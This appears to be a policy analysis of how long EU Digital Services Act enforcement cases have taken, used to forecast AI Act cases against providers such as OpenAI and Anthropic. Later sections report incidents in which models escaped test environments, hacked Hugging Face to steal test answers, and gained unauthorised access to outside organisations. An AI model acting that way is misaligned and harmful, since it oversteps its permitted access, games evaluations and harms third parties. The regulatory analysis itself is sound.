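Companies may also have less reason to settle than they once thought. Before the AliExpress fine, Loyens & Loeff advised that sufficient commitments might help a platform avoid a fine. AliExpress made commitments and still received the largest DSA fine so far. If other companies conclude that a partial settlement won't protect them, they may settle only if the deal closes the whole case.

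### Slow findings against Meta and TikTok

Even the same duty can take much longer to enforce against one platform than another. The Commission sent its findings on researchers' access to data to X after 207 days, to Meta after 542 and to TikTok after 613. X's failings may have been easier to prove. X approved no researcher's application before 26 January 2024, according to Fabbri, and its terms of service banned the automated collection of public data.

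The Commission's cases on addictive design took longer. In February 2026, 718 days after opening its case, it sent TikTok findings about infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It considered that TikTok had not adequately identified or reduced the risks of these features. Loyens & Loeff reported that TikTok called this an "entirely meritless depiction" of its platform. The Commission sent Meta findings on addictive design five months later.

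The "rabbit hole" findings of November 2026 went further because they challenged how TikTok selects what appears in users' feeds. Officials said no EU regulator had directly challenged the engagement-based recommendations of a major social network before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). One official described the investigation as "addressing a business model". TikTok had identified some of the issues in its own risk assessments, so the Commission didn't need to prove that every risk existed. It still had to show that TikTok's analysis and safeguards were inadequate, and it had no earlier case to follow.

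The European Commission issued its findings on scam advertisements 947 days after it opened the case against Meta in April 2024. It said millions of deceptive advertisements had drawn billions of views in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to make it seem that a public figure had profited from an investment. The Commission found that Meta had failed to assess such tactics properly and that its measures against fake accounts that post scams in bulk were too weak.

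Part of that evidence didn't exist when the case opened. The Commission noted that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta's duties began in 2023, so a fourth annual report would date from 2026. The Commission also used outside research, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints passed on by regulators in Ireland, Czechia and Austria. Waiting made the case stronger, because repeated failure is easier to prove than a single poor report. But the Commission may not have needed to wait so long, since it fined Temu mainly over one year's assessment.

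The Commission sent findings about keeping minors out to both the four pornography sites and Meta, but the sites received theirs after 303 days and Meta after 713. As Loyens & Loeff explain, the sites' content warnings did little to stop minors, and visitors could get in simply by declaring that they were old enough. Anyone can check that in a few seconds. Meta's findings concerned children under 13, and the Commission had to judge both how well Meta kept them from joining and how well it found and removed those who had already joined.

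The site's size made little difference to this speed. On the day the Commission opened its case against Stripchat, it also ended the site's status as a very large platform, because its audience had fallen below 45 million. Stripchat still received findings on the same day as Pornhub.

### Which explanations fit

Three companies have faced both allegations that officials could mostly check directly and allegations that called for a broader judgement about risk. The table sorts the findings against them by these two types, with the number of days from the opening of each case in brackets.

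| Company | Mostly checkable | Broader judgement about risk |
|---|---|---|
| X | Checkmarks, advertising archive and researchers' access (207) | Elections and public debate (none yet) |
| TikTok, main case | Advertising archive (451), researchers' access (613) | Addictive design (718), minors' accounts (886), "rabbit holes" (991) |
| Meta, both cases | Researchers' access and reporting tools (542) | Under-13s (713), addictive design (785), scam advertisements (947) |

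For each company, the Commission sent findings on the checkable allegations first. If the order were random, this would happen for both TikTok and Meta about one time in 40 (one in ten for TikTok's five sets of findings, multiplied by one in four for Meta's four). The evidence is weaker than that figure implies, because the two companies received findings on researchers' access on the same day, and anyone sorting the allegations now already knows the dates. The allegation about how X handles users' reports also fits the pattern badly, because the duty is fairly narrow but the Commission has yet to send findings on it.

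The pattern may exist because judgements about risk take longer, or because officials do the easy work first and leave the harder allegations until later. A case that contains only hard allegations will be slow if the first explanation is right, but it could be much faster than TikTok's if officials were mostly delaying the harder allegations to do easier work.

The Temu case gives some support to the queue explanation. Its first findings concerned a judgement about risk, and they took only 270 days. But officials could test that judgement by buying chargers and toys, and there is no equally simple test for whether a feed is addictive. The type of legal duty is therefore a poor guide to a case's speed on its own. A better guide is whether officials can get direct evidence that the company's own assessment is wrong.

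The number of allegations affects how long a case takes to finish more than how long it takes to reach first findings. X faced suspicions in five areas and still received findings sooner than any other company. Because the Commission can deal with allegations separately, a long list can even bring the first findings forward, by giving officials more chances to find something easy to prove. But it also makes a complete outcome much slower, as has happened regularly in DSA enforcement.

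The effect of a company's willingness to settle is less certain. The only fast settlement, TikTok Lite, involved a single feature, a threat of interim measures and an immediate suspension, and no other case shows which of these mattered most to its speed. Willingness also seems to depend on what a company would have to give up. TikTok agreed to drop a feature and improve its advertising archive, but it is fighting the findings on addictive design, which concern its main product.

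There is some evidence that the Commission gets faster once it has handled a similar case. It opened the AliExpress case 231 days before the Temu case, yet sent them their first findings only 40 days apart and fined Temu first. Both cases concerned illegal products on online marketplaces, so officials could probably reuse much of their work. But this is only one pair of cases, and the case against Shein, a third marketplace, doesn't continue the trend. Temu received its first findings after 270 days, and Shein had received none after 262 days, on 6 November 2026, so the Shein case could at best be slightly faster. The Shein case is broader, though, since it also covers addictive design and the transparency of recommendations.

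The pornography cases may have benefited from experience too. The Commission opened them a year after Meta's, when it had already investigated how two social media companies protected minors. Experience and an obvious breach would both have made the cases faster, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

The Commission also tends to act on several related cases at once. Meta and TikTok received findings on researchers' access on the same day, although TikTok's case had been open 71 days longer. The Commission opened its Snapchat case on the day it sent the pornography sites their findings. It may just prefer to announce related decisions together. Either way, a case can be delayed until similar ones are ready, so its length depends partly on what else the Commission is investigating.

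Staffing is the hardest explanation to test, because that would take figures for how many people worked on each case. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* describes an overlap between the jobs of the enforcement team in the Commission's digital department and the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose researchers inspect platforms' algorithms. The article describes the division of work between them as unclear. This could slow technical cases, but the article doesn't show that it has.

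Something at the Commission seems to have slowed several cases at once. It issued no preliminary findings between 12 July 2024 and 15 May 2025, although it had at least five proceedings open throughout. It has issued 16 of its 17 sets of findings since. A staff shortage, political caution or the change of commissioner from Breton to Henna Virkkunen could have caused the gap, or several cases may have needed more than a year of work. Whatever the cause, the cases from early 2024 may have had a delay that newer ones will avoid.

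### The dispute over the Commission's pace

The Commission denies that it has been slow. In June 2025 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Commission had taken "swift and decisive action". She also cited due process and the complexity of the cases. By that June the Commission hadn't fined anyone, and it had issued preliminary findings in only two proceedings and closed one, TikTok Lite.

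The complexity argument fits the long investigations of feeds and recommendations fairly well. The due-process argument is weaker, at least for X. The company's lawyers fought hard over access to the evidence, but the extra time to reply made up only 48 of the 511 days between the findings and the fine. The Commission also needed time to consider X's arguments and answer them carefully, but X's use of its rights doesn't obviously explain a wait of more than 14 months after its reply.

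Alexandre Alaphilippe runs EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation. In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) wrote that some scepticism about the length and secrecy of the X case might be legitimate, but called the Commission's preparation strong and diligent. Alaphilippe's main complaint was that the Commission had been too timid about its success. It announced the fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon and avoided saying whether X had paid.

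The Commission has drawn a more formal rebuke for its secrecy than for its speed. In November 2024 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called it maladministration for the Commission to withhold X's 2023 risk report based on a general presumption that such documents are confidential. The Commission was also slow to publish its decision fining X. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026, and the Commission followed in May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

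The secrecy makes the argument about pace hard to settle. An outsider can see that the Commission took 435 days after X's reply to issue a fine, but not how many people worked on the decision or how long a finished draft waited for approval. Critics therefore can't show that the Commission wasted time, although it hasn't justified taking that long.

X has the opposite complaint, that the Commission gave it too little opportunity to defend itself. Brandstätter and Hirst (2026), reporting for the regulatory news service MLex, expect EU judges to examine the rules on access to evidence and other companies to raise the same objections. X's parent company has already asked the court to cancel the decision, or at least the parts that apply to it, according to *Case T-120/26* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

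If the judges require wider access to evidence, later cases will probably take longer. The delay might be modest, since the whole dispute over access extended X's deadline by less than seven weeks. A ruling that cancelled the fine on procedural grounds would be more serious, because the Commission might have to repeat part of the case and would probably be more cautious in later ones.

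## How the AI Act's procedure could shorten or lengthen a case

The AI Act's procedure will probably make a whole case only a few months shorter or longer than a DSA case. It could have a bigger effect on the measured length, which is counted from the opening of proceedings, because the Commission can do most of its investigating before then.

Both laws leave the practical details to separate rules. The DSA's are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023). The rules for AI models, Regulation 2026/1755, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). That was eight days after the Commission gained its powers. The two sets of rules share much of their wording.

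The table shows how each step is likely to affect the length of a case, from the first question to the final decision. The estimates are rough judgements because no AI Act case has finished.

| Step | Main difference from the DSA | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | The AI Office can hold one at three different points | Adds one to three months each time |
| Information request | The Commission can fine a company for ignoring any request | Saves a few weeks if the company stalls |
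| Scientific panel alert | The AI Office must respond within two weeks | May start a case sooner |
| Model evaluation | Officials can test the model itself | Adds three to nine months if used |
| Interim measures | Available before an opening | None, unless they lead to a settlement |
| Commitments | Possible before an opening | Saves a year or more if they end the case |
| Reply to findings | At least 21 days instead of 14 | Adds a week at most |
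| Access to the file | Almost none | None |
| National authorities | No duty to consult them before a fine | Saves very little |

### Dialogue and information requests

An AI Act case may begin with talks that outsiders can't date. Since August 2025 the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models about how they assess and reduce risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these dialogues remain the Office's "first tool of choice", and it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

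The Act also provides for a more formal structured dialogue. The AI Office can hold one before requesting information, before requesting access to a model, and before requesting a measure such as a new safeguard. All three dialogues are optional and have no time limit. A case that included all of them might take three to nine months longer, with most of the extra time coming before it opens.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from campaigners who want the Commission to go further than asking questions and use the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to market removal and fines. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules without first holding a dialogue, testing the model or requesting a measure, so the shortest route to a fine is much the same as under the DSA.

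The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Under the DSA, a company can ignore a simple request without risking a fine, but the AI Act provides for only one kind of request (European Commission, *Article 91*), and a company that ignores it risks a fine.

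This means officials don't have to adopt a formal decision when a company stalls, which might save a few weeks. It doesn't help if officials have more questions after the company replies. By late November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, according to Uuk. It wanted to know how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

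The voluntary code of practice could speed up some cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to it, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), and the Future of Life Institute reports that the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Officials can check a specific promise more easily than a general duty to reduce risk, and in the DSA cases they generally dealt with checkable allegations first. But if a company broke a promise in the code, the Commission would still have to show that the company had also broken the Act.

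### Alerts, complaints and national authorities

Outside experts can also prompt a case. The AI Act's scientific panel has 60 independent members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can send the AI Office an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. A majority of the members must agree.

Under the panel's rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. This is the closest the procedure comes to a deadline for the Commission, but it covers only the start of a case. The two weeks don't begin until the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first. An alert could bring a case forward by months if officials would otherwise have ignored the problem, but it would make little difference to a case they were already pursuing.

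Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The document gives no deadline for dealing with complaints. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let the complainant comment before closing them, which could add a few weeks to a case that ends without a fine.

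The Commission alone enforces the rules for model providers, though national authorities can ask it to use its powers when they need help with their own work (activeMind.legal's *Article 88*). The AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it acts on a panel alert (the European Commission's *Article 90*).

Before fining X under the DSA, the European Commission had to consult a board of national regulators. Article 101 of the AI Act only requires the Commission to inform the AI Board about fines "as appropriate". This probably saves almost no time, because the regulators in the X case had given their views nearly 16 months before the fine.

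### Testing the model

The step most likely to lengthen an AI Act case is a model evaluation, in which officials or outside experts test the model themselves. Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office carry one out if the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board first. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk, so waiting for a meeting could take up to three and a half months. But Article 92 doesn't require a meeting, and a written consultation might take only a week or two.

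If the Commission wants outside experts, it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also choose from a standing list, but to set one up it would first have to publish a call for applicants. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The equivalent DSA rule goes back 24 months but covers only contracts with the company under investigation. The AI rule could therefore raise doubts about more people, especially if many of the best testers have recently worked for an AI company.

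Next, the European Commission adopts a decision setting out what access it needs and by when. The decision can specify how fast the model must respond and require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A provider may object to the choice of experts, but the rules contain no provision that an objection stops the work.

Companies may also dispute access. When the Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026, the business association AI & Partners complained that providers could not contest the terms before complying, according to PPC Land. A provider that refused access for that reason could delay the testing, but would risk a fine.

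Consulting the Board, choosing experts, arranging access and running the tests would take three to nine months in total, but this is a guess and could be too low if frontier models prove hard to evaluate. The Commission can avoid this delay when a company's own documents are enough to show a breach.

Under Article 93, the European Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, such as changes to a model's safeguards, only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A case that aims to make a model safer may therefore take longer than one that aims only at a fine.

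The provider also has a right to respond before the Commission imposes such a measure. SpringLex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) shows that the Act takes these rights from a 2019 law on product checks. That law normally gives companies at least ten working days to comment, so the effect on the timetable is small.

### Urgent orders and settlements

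The European Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings only if there is initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The order can keep a model off the market.

An interim order wouldn't speed up a fine, but it might push a company to settle, as the threat of such an order probably did in the TikTok Lite case. A similar settlement with an AI company could shorten the case by more than a year, though a company would probably fight harder for its main model.

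The power to adopt interim measures may also be open to legal challenge, because it appears in the Commission's implementing regulation but not in the Act's articles on enforcing the rules for model providers. A company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the Act doesn't contain. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it request the restriction or withdrawal of a model. Until a court settles the question, the Commission may prefer to use the powers that are clearly in the Act.

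Commitments could also keep some companies out of the list of opened cases. A provider offers them during a structured dialogue, so the European Commission could accept them before it opens a case.

The TikTok Lite case appears in the DSA data because the Commission opened proceedings before the company settled. If similar AI Act cases settle before proceedings open, the cases that do open will be the more contested ones. They will tend to take longer than DSA cases and end in fines more often, even if the Commission works at the same speed.

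The commitments must reduce a systemic risk, so a dispute over missing documentation or a weak copyright policy wouldn't qualify. The company could still fix the problem and hope that the Commission closed the case, but no binding decision would protect it. Even with binding commitments, the Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks them or if the model's risks change significantly.

### From preliminary findings to a fine

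Once the Commission has sent preliminary findings, the two procedures are almost identical. The minimum time for a reply is 21 days under the AI Act and 14 under the DSA. The March draft of the AI rules had also set it at 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The extra week may make no difference, because X had far longer than the DSA minimum and the AI rules also allow extensions.

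Both sets of rules limit the reply to 50 pages, or about 40,000 words at the maximum density, not counting supporting evidence in annexes. The DSA rules let a company ask for more pages if the issues are especially complex, but the AI rules don't. The fixed limit might save officials a few days of reading, but it also gives a company something to complain about in court, particularly if the case turns on difficult technical evidence.

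The rules on access to the file are also nearly the same. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file, and they have a week to ask for versions they can share with the company. The dispute over access added 48 days to X's deadline, and a similar delay could easily happen in an AI case.

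X's court challenge also matters for AI companies, because the AI Act's restrictions on access are worded much like the DSA's. If EU judges decide that the DSA's restrictions are unfair, the AI Act's will be in doubt too, and the Commission may have to slow down cases under both laws.

The DSA record is therefore most useful for this last stage. The three fines came roughly 10 to 17 months after the first findings. The AI Act's procedure gives no strong reason to expect a different range, although some DSA cases have already gone longer without a fine.

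### Why an AI case could look short

Under the AI Act, the Commission needs to open proceedings only when it is considering a fine. Before then, it can request information, test a model and request new safeguards. The DSA also lets the Commission investigate extensively before opening proceedings, but opening them gives it stronger powers, so it has more reason to open early than under the AI Act.

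Suppose a case needs four months of questions, six months of testing, four months to prepare the findings and another 12 months to reach a fine, for a total of 26 months. The table shows how the measured length changes if the Commission opens proceedings at different points.

| Months | Opens after the questions | Opens after the testing | Opens on the day of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question to opening | 4 | 10 | 14 |
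| Opening to findings | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Findings to fine | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Opening to fine** | **22** | **16** | **12** |
| **First question to fine** | **26** | **26** | **26** |

The work takes equally long each time, but the measured length of the case falls from 22 months to 12. If a forecaster had learned from earlier cases that a fine comes 22 months after an opening, and the Commission waited until after the testing to open the case, the forecast date for the fine would be six months too late. Before the opening, forecasts are more likely to be too early. A forecaster who expected an opening after four months would be too early by six months or more.

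The time from findings to fine is the same in all three versions. Once there are findings, a forecaster can count from their date and ignore when the case opened.

How much this will matter in the first AI cases is uncertain. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, it would do so about four months after the AI Office's first requests to model providers, which is close to the wait in the Temu case. Because the proceedings would open so early, most of the work would still remain.

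A long wait before a case opens doesn't guarantee quick findings either. The DSA case against Shein opened late and still had no findings by 6 November 2026. Officials may have done little work on it before it opened.

The best adjustment therefore depends on what the Commission has done before it opens a case. The ordinary DSA timing is a fair starting point if the Commission has only asked questions, but findings are likely to come sooner, perhaps by several months, if it has already evaluated the model.

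### Fines for withholding information or access

A company's first AI Act fine may have nothing to do with how well it manages risk. Article 101 gives the European Commission separate grounds to fine a provider that:

- ignores an information request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

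Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for giving misleading information is the same as for any other breach by a model provider. Under the DSA, it is 1% of turnover, much lower than for other breaches.

These breaches should be much easier to prove than an inadequate safety assessment. If a provider misses a deadline for giving access, the Commission has the dated decision and the provider's refusal as evidence. It must still send preliminary findings and give the provider time to reply, so a fine within weeks is very unlikely. A fine six to 12 months after the refusal seems plausible in a simple case, compared with two years or more in a case about risk management.

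None of the three DSA fines so far was for failing to answer a request, which suggests that such fines are uncommon. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the AI Office's questions, so an outright refusal looks unlikely for now. An incomplete or misleading answer seems more plausible but would be harder to prove, because officials might have to establish what the company knew about its own model before they could show that it had left something out.

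The first fine of any kind could come a year or more before the first fine for poor risk management. A forecast question worded only as "a fine" would cover both.

### The limitation period and older models

The five-year limitation period gives the Commission plenty of time. If a breach ended on 1 October 2026 and the Commission took no step that restarted the period, it could impose a fine until 1 October 2031. An information request on 1 March 2028 would start a new five-year period, ending on 1 March 2033. Later steps could extend the deadline again, but only to 1 October 2036, plus any time a decision in the case spent before the EU courts.

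Requests for access to a model and invitations to a structured dialogue also restart the five-year limitation period, so a company can't escape a fine by prolonging talks with the AI Office.

The transition period for older models could delay some cases. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, which is also when full enforcement against those models begins, according to PPC Land. If the AI Office found a problem in one of them in early December 2026, it might have to wait almost eight months before the problem could count as a breach.

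Companies have released many newer models since August 2025, and these get no extra time. The transition should therefore matter little for the current questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which concern incidents in recent months. (Whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing is a separate dispute.) A provider might still argue that a newer model is only an update of an older one, and the Commission would then have to settle that first.

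### Draft rules for AI products

Regulation 2026/1755 covers cases about models. The Commission hasn't yet finished the separate procedural rules for cases about products built on them. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that amendments to the AI Act in summer 2026 put two kinds of product under the Commission's direct control: AI that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT appears to fit both descriptions.

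The Commission published draft procedural rules on 12 October 2026, took comments until 9 November, and planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. They were still a draft on 19 November, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute broadly supported the rules but asked for equal treatment on time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

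Adopting the product rules by the end of 2026 looks optimistic. The Commission published its draft rules for models on 12 March 2026 and adopted them 130 days later, about three weeks after its target. At the same pace, it would adopt the product rules around 19 February 2027.

The delay won't slow a case about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. It could affect a case about ChatGPT as a product, because the draft covers a company's access to the evidence against it. But the company gets that access only after preliminary findings, which no DSA case has reached in less than 207 days, so the Commission will probably have adopted the rules well before it needs them.

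According to Rijo, the amendments also give the Commission stronger powers over these products than it has over models, including inspections and regular penalty payments for continued non-compliance. If an incident involved both a model and a product, officials could open a case under either set of powers, or one under each. Two cases would have separate durations, as with Meta's two DSA proceedings, so a forecaster would have to specify which one they were predicting.

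## How few firms, technical evidence and new model releases affect speed

An AI Act case that relies on a company's documents will probably take two or three months longer than a similar DSA case. If officials also have to test the model, it will probably take about eight or nine months longer. Both figures are judgements.

Some differences between platforms and AI developers should make enforcement faster. The AI Office has few companies to watch, and the two now answering its questions have publicly admitted to the incidents that prompted them. But its staff is small, safety tests are hard to repeat, and the companies release new models far faster than the Commission finishes cases.

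### How many companies the AI Office supervises

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to tell the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of such models, according to *Article 52* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Other sources allow a rough count of the companies behind these models.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Of the 21, probably only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have a model in the stricter tier. Adding xAI brings the total to seven.

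Some large developers haven't signed. Lawfare calls Meta the most prominent. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also covers three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A fourth Chinese developer, Moonshot, released a model in July 2026 that developers ranked above leading OpenAI and Anthropic models on a coding leaderboard, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). These five bring the total to about a dozen companies, though some may have no model above the threshold and the count may miss others.

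A dozen firms is fewer than the 28 services designated under the DSA, but the difference in the number of companies is smaller because one company often owns several services. For example, Reuters' *EU sends information request to 17 tech firms including Amazon, Apple, Meta* (2024) lists 17 services that belonged to 11 companies. However, the AI Office sent its first round of questions to more than 30 companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), because the basic duties also apply to developers of less capable models.

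The stricter tier is growing too. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the tier's threshold within months. Unless the Commission raises that threshold, the AI Office will soon have many more models to watch, even if they come from the same dozen companies.

### What a small group changes

With so few companies, officials can get to know each one before a case starts, and the compliance dialogues gave them a year to do so before enforcement began. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said the first requests skipped some providers because officials were already in close dialogue with them. Such prior contact could save up to two months of basic questions.

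Close contact has limits, though. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, who leads on AI for the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

With so few firms, each case also matters more to all of them. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic raise the question of whether the AI Act's research exemption covers model testing. Some lawyers say it does, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission's answer would affect how every frontier developer tests its models, so the Commission's lawyers have good reason to take their time.

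The DSA record gives only mixed support to the idea that first cases are slow. X, the first company to face proceedings, received its findings faster than any company since, but then waited longer for its fine than Temu or AliExpress did. A new legal question may therefore delay the decision more than it delays the findings. Allowing for an extra delay of up to three months seems reasonable.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also afford a strong legal defence, but so can Meta and TikTok, whose cases are already in the DSA data. The forecast therefore doesn't need extra time to account for the companies' wealth.

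The two inquiries may also affect each other's speed. They concern similar incidents, so officials can reuse questions and legal arguments. However, the Commission tends to announce related decisions together, so the harder case could delay the simpler one.

### Staff and caseload

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them when enforcement began (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). Those 71 are the fairest comparison with the DSA teams, because much of the rest of the Office does other work.

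The DSA teams appear considerably larger than the two AI units. The Commission hired 51 people for DSA work in 2024 and began looking for 60 more in April 2025, according to Euronews (2025). Those 111 posts alone exceed the staff of the two AI units. Lawfare adds that the DSA team had years of experience enforcing competition law.

But the DSA teams also have far more cases. In early December 2026, as many as 14 of their 16 proceedings were still at least partly undecided. The AI Office had no open proceedings and two in prospect. It could put ten people on each and still have half of its safety unit free.

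That unit can't work only on cases, however, because it also has to read the replies from the first round of requests, follow new models and handle incident reports. The AI Office has also taken on enforcement for AI products that companies build on their own models. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, the Commission had planned 53 extra posts, partly for this centralised enforcement. Not every new recruit will therefore work on frontier models.

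The two units are due to gain staff, but slowly. Politis reported that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across them during 2027, which would bring them to roughly 110 people. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) gave a figure of 38, probably for the same recruitment. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two units need at least 200 people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

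The DSA shows how a staff shortage might delay the first cases. Euronews reported that the Commission admitted recruitment in 2024 took longer than planned, leaving it with fewer people on average than it had forecast. The shortage overlapped with the ten months from July 2024 to May 2025 in which the Commission issued no preliminary findings. The pace picked up once it had more staff. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 DSA enforcement actions between May and autumn 2025, including the four cases against pornography sites.

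The timing makes a staff shortage a more convincing explanation for the gap, though it doesn't prove it, and the AI Office is now at a similar stage. If half of the ten-month gap came from understaffing, a comparable shortage could delay an AI case by up to five months. A delay of one to five months is a fair guess, since the AI Office has fewer cases to divide its staff among.

New posts can also take time to fill. The Commission spent about €8 million less on DSA staff in 2025 than it had estimated, according to a Politico report quoted by Jan Penfrat, who took this as a sign that it was struggling to recruit. The 40 new AI posts may therefore do more to speed up a decision in 2028 than preliminary findings in 2027.

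### What evidence an AI case needs

Officials could see several DSA breaches by using the service, and a few of the AI Act's duties are just as easy to check, such as the duty to publish a summary of the data used to train each model.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) shows how much outsiders can find out. Its researchers found 39 public summaries and thought that another 20 models should have had one. They graded most of the 39 C for transparency, and only one came from a Chinese company. They found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time.

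A case about a missing summary could move quickly, much as the findings against X did, but it would be a poor guide to how long a safety case would take. In a safety case, the Commission has to show that a company didn't properly assess or reduce a serious risk. The table lists the main kinds of evidence with the closest DSA equivalent.

| Evidence in an AI case | What it could show | Closest DSA equivalent |
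|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, a company's written rules for managing severe risks | What the company promised to do | Annual risk report |
| Evaluation results | What the company knew before an incident | Internal studies and data |
| Incident reports and computer logs | What the model did, and when staff noticed | Complaints and company replies |
| New tests of the model | Whether the safeguards work | Test purchases or use of the service |

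The first three kinds are mostly documents, and the code of practice makes some of them easier to judge. Signatories promise to base decisions about developing, releasing or using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They also promise to define and document who is responsible for those risks, as the Future of Life Institute's comparison shows. Officials can ask for the record of a particular decision and check its date. If the record doesn't exist, its absence is good initial evidence for a case.

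Officials can also check a written assessment against events, much as they checked Temu's assessment against test purchases. If an AI company had written that its models couldn't leave a test environment, an escape would be similarly direct evidence that the assessment was wrong. If the company had correctly identified the risk and accepted it, officials would have to show that accepting it was unreasonable, which is harder.

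### What the companies have already disclosed

AI developers publish an unusual amount about their own failures. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including Sol, had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. The models then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said its models had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations during testing, AFP reported.

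These disclosures spare officials the work of proving that the incidents happened. System cards, which companies publish with new models to report test results and known risks, can help in the same way. If a card describes a weakness and the company releases the model without fixing it, the Commission has evidence of what the company knew and when.

But companies choose what to include in a disclosure. The Next Web reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, and that the office judged them insufficient. By late November, about four months after the disclosures, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. It may also need to know what the companies expected, which safeguards they had in place and how soon anyone noticed, which it can't infer just from the fact that a model escaped.

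The larger problem is that much of the evidence comes from the company under investigation. An open letter summarised by Uuk points out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to check their claims, including their evaluation results. Companies may also be less open in public if openness leads to fines. A company whose system card is quoted in preliminary findings may write the next one more cautiously, which would slow later cases.

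DSA cases give a rough idea of how much time a disclosure might save. TikTok received its first findings on a mostly checkable allegation 267 days before its first findings on an allegation that required a broader judgement about risk. For Meta, the gap was 171 days. A disclosure would probably save less than these gaps of about six to nine months, because it settles only the factual part of an AI case and the AI Office would still have to judge the firm's risk management. A saving of two to four months seems plausible.

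### Why model tests are hard to repeat

A test of an AI model can give different results each time, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A small change early in a long task can lead the model to do something quite different later. This matters most for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous with probability $p$ in each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

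$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the model tries to escape in one test run out of 1,000, testers have only a 26% chance of seeing it happen in 300 runs. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. That is slow and expensive if each run is an agent working for several hours, and a company could still argue that a failure to reproduce the behaviour shows its safeguards work.

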